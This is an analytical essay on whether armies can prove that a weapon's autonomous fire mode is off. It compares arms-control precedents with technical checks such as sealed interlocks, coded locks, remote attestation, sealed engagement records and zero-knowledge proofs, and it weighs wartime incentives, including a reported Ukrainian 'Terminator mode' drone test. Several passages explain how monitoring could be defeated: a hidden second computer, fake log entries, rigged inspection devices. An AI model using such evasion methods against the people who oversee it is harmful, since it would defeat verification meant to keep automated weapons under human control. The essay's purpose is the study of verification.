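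Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford nuclear scientist, visited North Korea in February 2008. In a report published by the Nautilus Institute (2011), he wrote that the country had finished 10 of the 12 actions by the officials' count, and was deliberately slowing the last two so that the other countries could catch up on their side of the deal. He thought the leadership had decided to end plutonium production if the others kept their commitments, but had retained "a hedge to be able to restart the facilities".

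That June, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower. In August it stopped the disablement work, and in September it said it was preparing to restart, as PBS (2008) reported. Outsiders could follow much of this closely because American monitors and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were still there. In late September the IAEA confirmed that its seals were in place at the fuel plant and the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

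American officials had estimated that North Korea would need at least a year to reverse all 11 disablement steps. According to The Korea Times (2008), Hecker told Congress that North Korea would need 6 to 18 months, depending on how far the work went, to resume producing about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) described the first reversals as a serious political signal but physically quite limited.

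North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and announced that autumn that it had extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel. The reactor itself did not run again until 2013. The well-publicized demolition of its cooling tower did not prevent the restart, because river water could cool the reactor instead. The long delay was probably due as much to politics as to engineering, so it does not show that disablement was harder to reverse than Hecker thought.

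### What made a conversion believable

The cases differ in how much the owner changed and how much the other side could see.

| Case | What changed | Time to reverse | What outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pledge | Target data | Seconds to minutes | Nothing | Fewer accident risks, no protection against a deliberate attack |
| B-1B | Welds, connectors, destroyed pylons | Unclear | One base a year | No major dispute |
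| B-52H | Switch, box, connectors | Unclear | A demonstration, then inspections until 2020 | Disputed; reversible now the treaty is over |
| Trident tubes | Components removed, tube sealed | Perhaps 17 months at the original pace | A demonstration, then inspections until 2020 | Understanding reached, never tried |
| Aegis Ashore | Equipment left out | Unclear | Launchers visible, interiors closed | Disputed until the treaty ended |
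| Yongbyon | Equipment removed and stored, fuel partly unloaded | 6 to 18 months | Almost constant presence | Abandoned within a year |

A slow reversal is useful mainly because it gives other countries time to react. They have that time only if they find out early:

Warning time = time needed to restore the function − time until outsiders notice

North Korea needed many months to restore the capability at Yongbyon, and outsiders would have noticed within days, so other governments had most of a year to respond. Under the 1994 pledge, a missile crew needed only minutes to reverse the change and no outsider would have noticed, so there was no warning. The B-1B arrangement provided less warning than its reputation suggests, because visits were a year apart and the Air Force might have converted several aircraft back to nuclear use in between. Russia could accept that because its satellites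 also watched the bases, and because a few extra nuclear bombers would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

Advance warning of a violation also does not make an owner keep a promise. North Korea made large physical changes and let foreigners watch, yet it abandoned the agreement. The B-1B conversion lasted at least partly because the Air Force had stopped wanting the function years earlier. The promises that have lasted may be the ones that were easiest to keep. If so, they are a poor guide to how an army will behave when it is keeping a function for emergencies.

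A right to inspect also doesn't help unless the other side uses it. By 2023 Russian diplomats had helped work out a measure for the Trident tubes, but Russia still would not send inspectors. Perhaps its officials expected to learn little, or perhaps they found it more useful to keep complaining than to get an answer.

### Few bombers and many turrets

Drones and turrets may number in the tens of thousands, while missiles and bombers are few, but a random sample of the same size detects cheating nearly as well in the larger fleet if cheating is equally common. Suppose five of the 41 converted B-52Hs secretly still had their nuclear equipment. Inspectors who chose 10 of the 41 at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of missing all five. If the same share of 10,000 turrets, about 1,220, could secretly fire on their own, inspectors who chose 10 at random would have about a 27 per cent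 chance of missing them all.

Random inspections work only if the list of weapons is complete. A B-52H is 48 metres long and kept at a known base, so Russia could check the American list by satellite. A Bullfrog turret would fit in a shed, where a satellite couldn't see it. If an army left 1,000 turrets off its list, inspectors could examine every declared gun and find nothing wrong. An army could give each turret its own number, as New START did with bombers, but a number on the housing wouldn't show what software was inside.

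Inspections also give less assurance about software locks once the inspectors have left. Mechanics have to reverse the B-52H conversion one aircraft at a time, but networked turrets could be unlocked together, with almost no warning even if inspectors came every week. In this respect, a software-locked turret is more like a detargeted missile than a converted bomber.

If only the operator's button can close a turret's firing circuit, the turret is more like a Trident tube, because an inspector can seal the place where someone would have to alter the circuit. If rewiring the whole fleet takes several weeks, as estimated earlier, monthly visits would give little or no warning, but weekly visits might give useful warning.

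The treaty cases most similar to armed turrets are also the disputed ones. A turret's owner wants to keep using it and switch off only one function, just as the Air Force wanted to keep flying the B-52H with conventional weapons. The Bullfrog's software protections resemble the American answer on Aegis Ashore, since both rely on outsiders accepting that a machine with suitable hardware lacks the instructions to do something. The United States could not persuade Russia of this about two well-known sites on land, and an arms maker that says it about guns all over the world has a harder task.

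The United States and Russia could also trade inspections, because each wanted to see the other's bombers. A small state beside the airfield may have no turrets that the airfield's owner wants to inspect, and so be unable to offer the same trade.

SALT II's solution would avoid some of these problems. A treaty could classify a turret as autonomous if it can track and aim, unless it has a visible physical difference that stops it from firing on its own. Owners would have a reason to build such a difference into their guns, and inspectors would not have to judge anyone's software or intentions. But the rule would cover a great many guns whose owners never planned to let them fire on their own, and armies that control their turrets by radio would have no physical difference to show.

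## What technical means could prove that the function is off?

Russian inspectors could check a converted B-1B by looking at a weld, but a turret whose autonomous fire is off only in software has no comparable physical feature to inspect. An owner who wants a neighbouring state to believe the assurance therefore has to add something the neighbour can check. The options range from a sealed switch to cryptographic methods from the 1980s, and they differ in what they prove, what they assume and how many of the owner's secrets they expose.

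### A switch that only a hand can close

The simplest candidate is the interlock in the airfield turret's firing circuit. Software controls the first of its two contacts, but only the button in the operator's hut can close the second, so even a complete rewrite of the turret's software could not close both.

To make this believable, the neighbour's inspector checks the wiring, shuts the junction boxes and puts a tamper-evident seal on each. In one type that nuclear inspectors use, closing the seal cuts some of its optical fibres at random, so light shining through it makes a pattern that is very hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks that it is the same at the next visit. A missing or different seal shows that somebody opened the box, though the seal can't keep anyone out.

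If the seals are intact, nobody has rewired the boxes since the first visit, when the computer could not fire the gun alone. The owner reveals little, because the inspector learns how the firing circuit runs but never sees the radar, the software or the targeting model.

This assumes that the inspector found every path to the trigger and that nobody can open and reclose a seal without leaving a trace. It also assumes that a person presses the button. If the crew tapes the button down for the night, the second contact stays closed and the computer decides when to fire. A timer that opens the contact two seconds after each press would defeat the tape, but not a small motor that pushes the button whenever the computer signals, so the inspector would also have to look inside the hut. Even when the operator presses the button, the press doesn't show which drone the operator meant, because the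 gun could swing to another drone within the two seconds.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a similar separation for drones in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He suggested that a treaty could require a physical gap between a human-piloted weapon's onboard computer and the circuits that launch its missile or drop its grenade. Without that gap, a state could reprogram all its weapons at once after the inspectors left. He also wanted the number of piloted weapons to correspond to the number of piloting stations, because an army with 1,000 drones and ten stations would find it hard to argue that a person flies each drone.

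A drone has no cable to its pilot, so the command to fire must reach it some other way. One possibility is a separate radio receiver wired only to the firing circuit. The onboard computer could then fire only by sending that receiver a command it accepts. To prevent that, a valid command would have to include a code that the computer does not have.

### Codes that someone else holds

The United States has put coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the locks are meant to stop, but the original worry was America's allies. Around 1960, American officials visiting an air base in Germany found a German pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American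 control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

A weapon with a PAL stays locked until someone enters a code, which a distant authority releases only after deciding to allow use. The earliest PALs were mechanical locks with three digits. A later model takes 12 digits, which allows a trillion codes, and the more advanced models disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A weapons designer whom Bellovin quotes compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". An attempt to cut around the lock also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

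A similar lock could guard the turret's AUTO mode, but its value would depend on who holds the code. If the owner's defence ministry holds it, the crew cannot switch to AUTO on its own. That would help prevent accidents and disobedience, but it would not reassure a neighbour who is worried about the ministry itself.

If an international body holds the code, the ministry needs foreign consent to use AUTO. The neighbour would learn a good deal from knowing that the body had never released the code. But few armies would accept the arrangement, because the body might refuse or fail to answer during an attack.

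A lock on a gun is also much easier to bypass than one on a nuclear bomb. A nuclear weapon explodes properly only if its parts work in an exact sequence, so designers could build the lock into those parts and make the weapon ruin itself if anyone interfered. A machine gun only needs something to pull the trigger, so a mechanic can get around a coded lock by fitting a second motor to do that.

The people who operate a lock may not want it either. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that for years the code for launching Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with other devices called use control systems. Whichever device it was, if Blair was right about the zeros, an outsider who knew only that the missiles had coded locks would have thought them much better protected than they were.

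PALs reveal almost nothing to outsiders. The United States has published little about how they work, and it has no need to, because the person it wants to reassure is its own president. A neighbouring state would need to see the lock and be sure that no wiring bypassed it before it could treat the lock as evidence.

### A signed report of the loaded software

Remote attestation is a signed report from a protected chip stating which software a computer has loaded. Many ordinary laptops have such a chip. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, often 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

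Before any check, the army and the neighbour agree which software the turret should run and what value it should produce.

1. The crew switches the turret on. A short program in permanent memory, which no update can change, runs first.
2. This program computes the hash of the next program before starting it, and sends the hash to the chip.
3. The chip mixes the hash into a value that it already holds. Software on the turret can add to this value but cannot set it to a number of its choice.
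4. Each program does the same for whatever loads next, until the chip has taken in the fire-control program, the settings file and the targeting model.
5. The inspector sends a challenge, which is a long random number generated for this one check.
6. The chip signs its value together with the challenge, using a secret key that should never leave the chip.
7. The inspector verifies the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and compares the value with the agreed one.

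The mixing in the third step follows a simple rule:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any program in the sequence changes the final result, and no program that loads later can restore the expected one. The fresh challenge stops the army from saving a good report on Monday, loading an autonomous build on Tuesday and sending Monday's report again.

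A matching value shows that this computer loaded exactly the agreed files when it last started, but not what the turret has done since. If the agreed software includes an AUTO mode that the crew can select while the turret is running, the report will be the same whichever mode they choose. Attestation is therefore much more useful when the agreed software has no AUTO mode.

### From source code to the installed file

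A matching hash also doesn't prove that the agreed files wait for an operator before firing. Someone has to check that by reading the source code, but the chip hashes the compiled file. An inspector who has read harmless source code still needs to know that the file on the turret was compiled from it.

An inspector can compile the same source and compare the hashes, but with ordinary software they often differ even when everyone is honest. The compiler may put the date, time or name of its working folder into the file, and two computers may combine the parts in a different order. Any such difference produces a completely different hash, so the inspector can't tell whether a mismatch comes from something harmless, such as a date, or from a hidden AUTO mode.

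A reproducible build removes these differences. The programmers fix the date, the folder names, the order of the parts and the exact version of every tool, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The army and the inspector can then each build it on their own computers and compare the results. A compiler could still secretly add a function, as Ken Thompson described. They can make that harder by rebuilding the compiler from its own source with an unrelated compiler and checking that the results match.

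The source code reveals far more than the signed report, which contains only a number. The army could limit what the inspector sees by moving the final decision to fire into a small separate controller with its own chip. The inspector would then read only that controller's code, perhaps a few hundred lines, and not the software that recognises drones. This works only if nothing except the controller can activate the trigger.

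Customers could ask for the same evidence. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief on African states, which often cannot verify the software functions of the weapons they buy. It cites a count of 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. The brief recommends that contracts require checks at delivery and after every update. A buyer is better placed than a neighbouring state to get this evidence, because it has the weapon and can refuse to pay.

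### The computer that sends no report

Someone could wire a second computer, the size of a matchbox, to the turret's trigger and use it to fire the gun. The first computer would keep sending perfect reports, and they would all be true, because the protected chip measures only the software of the computer it belongs to. An army could even remove the first computer from the turret and have it answer the inspector's challenges from somewhere else.

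*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that, in AI data centres, checks on how chips run AI models give high confidence only if they cover virtually all the relevant groups of chips. Checks on a turret would likewise have to cover every computer that could make it fire.

In CSET's *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt also suggests two methods that might help. Inspectors could look for AI chips and trace which parts of the weapon they control. They could also attach a monitor that picks up the faint radiation electronics give off as code runs, and look for changes from the approved pattern. Tracing the connections is more promising. Finding an AI chip proves little because the turret needs one for tracking anyway, and the change from "ready and approved" to "ready" needs no AI. A change that small might also be hard to detect in the radiation. Mittelsteadt says both methods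 need more research.

An inspector who has to trace the wires to the trigger anyway might do better to ask for a contact that a person must close by hand, which gives stronger assurance for about the same work. Attestation is most useful where such a contact is impossible, as on a radio-controlled boat, or between visits, when a remote check takes almost no effort.

The inspector must also trust the chip, but researchers with physical access have defeated some chips of this kind. A neighbour might also suspect that the maker kept a copy of the secret key. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security chip built to the same specification, with the device locking down if the two outputs differ, so a backdoor in one chip would not be enough to compromise the device. An army might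 fear that its neighbour's chip would lock its guns during an attack, although the neighbour would have the same fear about the army's chip.

They also propose that independent testers examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. That sampling rate is much too low for a small fleet, because even if all 200 turrets had compromised chips, the chance of testing one would be only 18 per cent.

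### A sealed record of every shot

On the turret, the tamper-resistant records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 would work as follows.

When a drone crosses the fence and the operator approves a shot, the console saves what the screen showed, the commands, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps these records. The operator and commander also each carry a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.

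A device in the hut, called a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A second glass box on the gun detects the shot, notes the time and stores a hash of the gun's own data. Straight after the shot, the console sends its hash and time to the box on the gun, as evidence that the two were in contact. An international organisation collects the hashes at regular inspections.

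Months later, the neighbour claims that the turret fired on its own. The organisation asks the army for the original record, computes its hash and compares the result with the one it already holds. If the army has altered even one frame of the video, the two will differ. The record must also show that the approval came before the shot. An approval at 21:04:13.2 could have caused a shot at 21:04:13.3, but not one at 21:04:12.9. The two clocks must agree closely, because an error of half a second could make an approved shot look autonomous, or the reverse.

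The scheme exposes little until someone disputes a shot. A hash reveals nothing useful about hours of video. An outsider could guess a very short record, such as "target 4, approved", by hashing every likely wording, but the army can prevent this by adding a random number to the record before computing the hash. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects the organisation to ask for originals only when they no longer matter to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

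A careless cheat would be easy to catch, because a shot with no approval would appear in the gun's box and not in the console's. A more careful army could make the console create an entry for every shot, with a hash of meaningless data. That would look normal until someone asked for the original. Altmann suggests choosing records at random as well as investigating complaints, and the chance of success is easy to estimate:

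chance of finding a false record ≈ 1 − (1 − share that are false)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of records the organisation opens. If 50 of the fleet's 10,000 records in a year were false, opening 100 would give about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one, and opening 600 would give about a 95 per cent chance.

Forged video is harder to deal with. The hash proves that the army has not changed the record since the shot, but not that the original record was true. A forger would have to finish the video before the glass box computed its hash, and the video would have to show the drone that the gun then hit. That is difficult for an army with little time, though perhaps less so than in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving which person gave a command is hard, and claim only that their evidence would be difficult to forge.

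The scheme also works less well for weapons that destroy themselves when they strike. Altmann proposes that an attack drone send its data to the control station before it hits the target. If the enemy jams the link in the last minute before the strike, the record stops just when software is most likely to take over. The record could still show that an operator had picked the target earlier.

Even perfect records prove only that a person approved the recorded shots, because an AUTO mode that nobody has used yet would leave no trace in them.

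Altmann thinks the scheme would not be very difficult technically, because armies already record remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely used. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone but less certain for one that costs a few hundred dollars. He says the glass boxes still need development and testing, and researchers have yet to study systematically how a state might cheat.

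### Answering one question without showing the design

An army may refuse to let foreigners read any of its code. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same refusal, because states keep a warhead's design secret even when they want to prove that the warhead is there. Fujimoto and Benz cite the INF Treaty as a case where verification needed creative solutions. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which travelled in a closed canister that could have hidden an SS-20. Inspectors measured the neutrons outside the unopened canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the neutron pattern showed which missile was inside.

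An information barrier applies this idea to measurements that would reveal secrets. A closed device takes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed rule and shows only a green or a red light. British and Norwegian scientists built a prototype for warhead inspections and tested it on ordinary radioactive sources instead of a warhead.

For the turret, the device would be a small computer that checks the firing software for any path to the trigger that bypasses approval, and lights a green lamp if it finds none. The inspector has to believe that the lamp isn't wired to stay green, and the army has to believe that the device doesn't store a copy of the code. After the test, the army will not let the inspector take away a computer that has held its secrets. The army could instead bring ten identical devices, from which the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine away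 to dismantle. If the army had rigged only one, there would be a one in ten chance of the inspector using it. If it had rigged more, the inspector would find a rigged device among the nine.

The light shows only the answer to the question both states agreed on beforehand. The check also depends on some assurance that the file the device reads is the one on the turret, which again calls for attestation or a sealed cable.

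A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for a trusted device to see the code. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to him, and a soldier says that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The soldier then says whether the inspector swapped them. A soldier who could see no difference would be right half the time by luck, so the chance of being right *n* times in a row would be 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the balls differ but does not know which is red.

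Cryptographers can do the same with statements about computer files. The army would give the inspector the hash of its firing program and a proof that the program with this hash never outputs "fire" when the "approved" input is off. The inspector's computer could check the proof without seeing the program. A matching attestation report would link the hash to the turret.

The proof would cover only the program, not the second computer. It could not show whether the "approved" input came from a person, from tape holding down a button or from another program.

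Some cryptocurrencies already use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the details of payments. Producing a proof usually takes far more computing than running the program itself. That might be manageable for a small firing controller designed for the purpose, but much less so for a targeting model with millions of parameters. Physicists at Princeton have also demonstrated a physical version on metal cubes, which uses neutrons to compare two objects and reveals only whether they match. Information barriers are closer to field use because working prototypes exist, but these measure radiation, not software.

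### What exists and what is still a proposal

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, because governments may one day want to limit how rivals train powerful AI models. Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level already handled in nuclear arms control. That preparation would include developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

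Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely separate ways to check a data centre. One uses security features inside the AI chips, and two use devices attached from outside, such as network taps and power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Some of the chip features are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a computer start only approved software. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

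These methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so not all of them suit a turret. A power meter can help reveal that a data centre is doing more work than its operator declared, but it would not distinguish a gun that waits for approval from one that doesn't. The human sources may be more useful for turrets, because the technicians who load the software and the crews who press the button would know if the turrets had started to fire without approval, and 200 turrets need many such people.

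Network taps also suit a turret, because only one cable runs to the hut. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre and computing hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, much as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. The taps use passive splitters, which only divide the light in an optical fibre, so neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. On the turret, a splitter could copy every command from the hut, so an auditor could spot a shot that had no command before it. Cankaya and colleagues have specified their device but not built it, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

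*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, describes another system that engineers could in principle build from ordinary parts, though it too is still a design on paper. The design requires guards, access controls and inspections, and does not rely on seals or secret keys alone to protect against tampering. Unlike a data centre, which stays in one place, a gun on a truck near a front line cannot meet those requirements, so a scheme that depends on a chip or a seal alone would be weaker there.

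*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a modern equivalent of the coded lock, a proposal for AI chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had signed their approval. The circuit that checks a signature would need only about 40,000 transistors. But nobody has built a prototype or settled what the chip should do when one party fails to respond. If a similar lock controlled a turret under attack, a missing response would have to be dealt with in seconds.

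Aarne and Petrie come closest to addressing the turret's problem when they consider whether a protected chip in a drone could prove to another state that the drone needs a person in the loop. If the chip only reported, the owner could stop the reports and break the commitment at any moment. A chip that enforced the rule would give stronger assurance, but they call this idea "still quite speculative". They don't know how to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war comes. A chip can't easily determine even that it is controlling a drone.

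Access can often make up for missing technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off AI hardware whenever the available checks could not give enough assurance, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that it stayed off. Inspectors could easily confirm that a turret had no power, but a turret without power could not stop any drones.

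### Which claims each method supports

None of these researchers reports a trial on a real weapon. A sealed hand switch combined with engagement records looks like the best of these methods for a turret controlled by cable. The switch limits what the computer can do, and the records help show whether someone bypassed it. For weapons that take orders by radio, attestation and engagement records are probably the best available, but they leave more room for cheating.

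| Method | Is the function off now? | Will it stay off? | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hand switch | Yes, if the inspector found every path to the trigger | Until someone rewires the gun or automates the button | Yes, at each visit |
| Code held by the owner's government | Yes for the crew, no for the government | Until the government releases the code | No |
| Code held by an international body | Yes, unless something bypasses the lock | Until the body releases the code or a mechanic bypasses the lock | Partly; the body knows whether it released the code |
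| Remote attestation with a reproducible build | Yes for the computer that reports, if its software has no AUTO mode | Until someone loads other software | Yes, while the owner keeps answering challenges |
| Sealed engagement record | Not shown | Not shown, though the risk of exposure may deter use | Only whether a person approved past shots, months later |
| Information barrier | Yes for the software it reads | Not shown | Yes, if both states trust the device |
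| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes for one program, if attestation links it to the gun | Not shown | Yes for that program, without seeing its code |

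## Would a state keep the function off in a war?

A sealed switch or a signed software report can show a neighbouring state that the airfield turret needs its operator's approval to fire this month, as long as the owner lets inspectors in and answers their challenges. The neighbour is more worried about a month when drones come over the fence every night. In peacetime, an army can sincerely promise to require operator approval because waiting for it puts the army at almost no disadvantage.

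### Why approval costs more in wartime

Approval needs a link between the weapon and a person, and jamming can break a radio link. Ukraine's small attack drones give some idea of how much that matters. A pilot normally steers the drone by video until it hits, but some drones now carry software that steers the last stretch after the pilot has picked the target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports CSIS's finding that this software raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit then often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and one company sells the module for $50 to $100.

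A person still chooses the target, so this isn't autonomous fire, and part of the improvement comes from compensating for pilots' lack of skill. But if letting the software choose the target too brought even half as large an improvement, a losing army would find it hard to refuse.

Armies at war also run short of operators. According to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term plan is to let operators work from anywhere in the country, which would keep a person in charge. The ultimate goal is full drone autonomy, which might remove human control.

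Large, fast attacks leave an operator too little time to approve each target. Suppose the turret has the Bullfrog's range of 800 metres and drones approach at 50 metres a second. Each drone is in range for 16 seconds, so an operator who needs four seconds per approval can approve four. If ten arrive together, six get through even if the gun never misses. Before selecting AUTO, the army could have the operator approve all ten as one group, or start approving when radar first picks them up. Against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the operator would have less than three seconds.

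War also makes autonomous fire more dangerous. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. Russian jamming may have confused the drone's autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* (roughly, "Autonomous weapons: the UK opens the door to killing without human control"). So jamming can give an army a reason to switch the function on and also make the function work worse.

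### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

If a claim made in June 2026 is true, Ukraine has already let drones choose their own human targets at least once. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described this "Terminator mode" to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* retells his account of the 2024 test with ten drones. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the people who sent them concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

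According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's government is unlikely to confirm the test, because officially the country has no weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal (2026) had reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which would need a person only at the last step, and a story about such drones working is good advertising. But he probably didn't invent all of it, because he was at his own government's embassy event, describing something that government says it doesn't do.

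The evidence for the deaths is weaker than the evidence for the flight. The drones sent back no pictures, so even the people who launched them had to infer the result from what was on the ground afterwards, and another weapon could have killed the soldiers. It is reasonable to believe that Ukraine tried something like this once, and to treat the killings as unproven.

Ukraine also has a rule against it. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, while Small Wars Journal describes a wider ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. The narrower version fits better with the guidance software that Ukrainian drones already use. Neither account makes clear whether the ban applied in 2024, but if so, it did not prevent the test. Other officials at the press event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies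 how to relax the ban.

If the account is true, ten drones hit about three targets. By CSIS's figures, ten drones with a human pilot and the guidance software might have hit five to ten. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how many targets there were to find, but one academic who spoke to New Scientist similarly concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. Ukraine may have left the function off afterwards mainly because it didn't work very well, and that reason disappears as the software improves. The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russia was willing to accept poor results.

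### Britain's exceptional cases

Britain has begun to discuss dropping the approval requirement even though it is not fighting a war of this kind. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for context-appropriate human involvement in targeting. In February 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, the Ministry of Defence began to review its rules on autonomous systems because it thought they were outdated.

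In late May Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that the country must be able to take the person out of the process when necessary, since its adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to the Greek news site in.gr, which relayed the interview, he saw no conflict with government policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official, possibly Carns himself, saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", and reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

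Carns has a point about the policy. The phrase "appropriate to the context" does not commit Britain to having a person approve every shot, and a minister could decide that very little human involvement is appropriate in a mass attack. Britain has also told the United Nations that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but a government could change that plan.

An exception of this kind also affects what the army buys in peacetime. The army can let a weapon fire without an operator's approval in an emergency only if the weapon can already fire on its own and somebody has tested that function. A policy that requires approval but allows exceptions therefore leads to weapons with a working autonomous fire function that is switched off.

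The debate has continued under a new government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI. In November Overton (2026), writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence in *Autonomous military targeting*, raised concerns about human control and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain would struggle to find out whether removing the operator had killed more civilians.

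### When it pays to switch the function on

A very simple model shows how war can change the decision. Suppose a state gains something by letting its weapons fire alone, and pays a penalty if other states find out. It keeps the function off if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Dividing both sides by the penalty gives the chance of detection that is needed:

chance of detection > gain ÷ penalty

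Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters, so the units are arbitrary. If the gain in peacetime is 2 and the penalty is 10, the state keeps its promise when the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. If war raises the gain to 8, for the reasons above, and cuts the penalty to 6, the chance of detection would have to be above 133 per cent, so no inspection scheme could be good enough.

| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Detection must exceed |
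|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| War | 8 | 6 | 133%, which is impossible |
| War, with allies who would stop sending arms | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| War, with spare operators and buried cables | 3 | 6 | 50% |

The penalty for turning the function on may fall in war, because an enemy that is already attacking has little left to threaten and friendly states hesitate to punish a country that is defending itself. But Ukraine depends on foreign weapons, so its suppliers could make the penalty larger in war than in peace if they cared enough about operator approval.

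The measures in the last row of the table may be more useful in practice. An army that trains spare operators and buries its communication cables, which can't be jammed, gains less from letting weapons fire without human approval. This helps it keep its promise to leave the function off, even if no other state is checking.

A government also gives less weight to a penalty that comes late. If it expects a two-year delay, as with the ten drones, and cares half as much about a penalty that far away, it would treat a penalty of 6 as 3.

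The model also treats the state as one decision-maker, but troops could break a government's promise without the government deciding to. If the turret has an AUTO switch, the decision may fall to a sergeant weighing survival against a reprimand. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that American commanders may come to see removing people from firing decisions as a practical necessity and not wait for formal approval.

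A state that would gain almost nothing by turning the function on will keep it off, whatever it intends to do later. Ten peaceful years of operator approval therefore give a neighbour very little evidence of what the state would do in the first week of a war.

### Whether a rival can react in time

Even a promise that the owner will break can protect a neighbour, provided the neighbour has time to do something about it. The condition is

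detection time + response time < reversal time

Suppose the army has 200 turrets and the neighbour needs 10 days to respond, perhaps by moving its aircraft and bringing up its own defences. If only a software setting keeps autonomous fire off, one network command can restore it in about a minute. If each turret has a sealed interlock, suppose one team of electricians can rewire all 200 in 21 days.

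| How the function is off | Detection, at worst | Response | Total | Reversal time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software setting, weekly visits | 7 days | 10 days | 17 days | a minute | No |
| Software setting, constant monitoring | seconds | 10 days | 10 days | a minute | No |
| Sealed interlock, weekly visits | 7 days | 10 days | 17 days | 21 days | Yes, by 4 days |
| Sealed interlock, monthly visits | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days | 21 days | No |

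Better monitoring cannot rescue the software setting, because the response alone takes far longer than the reversal.

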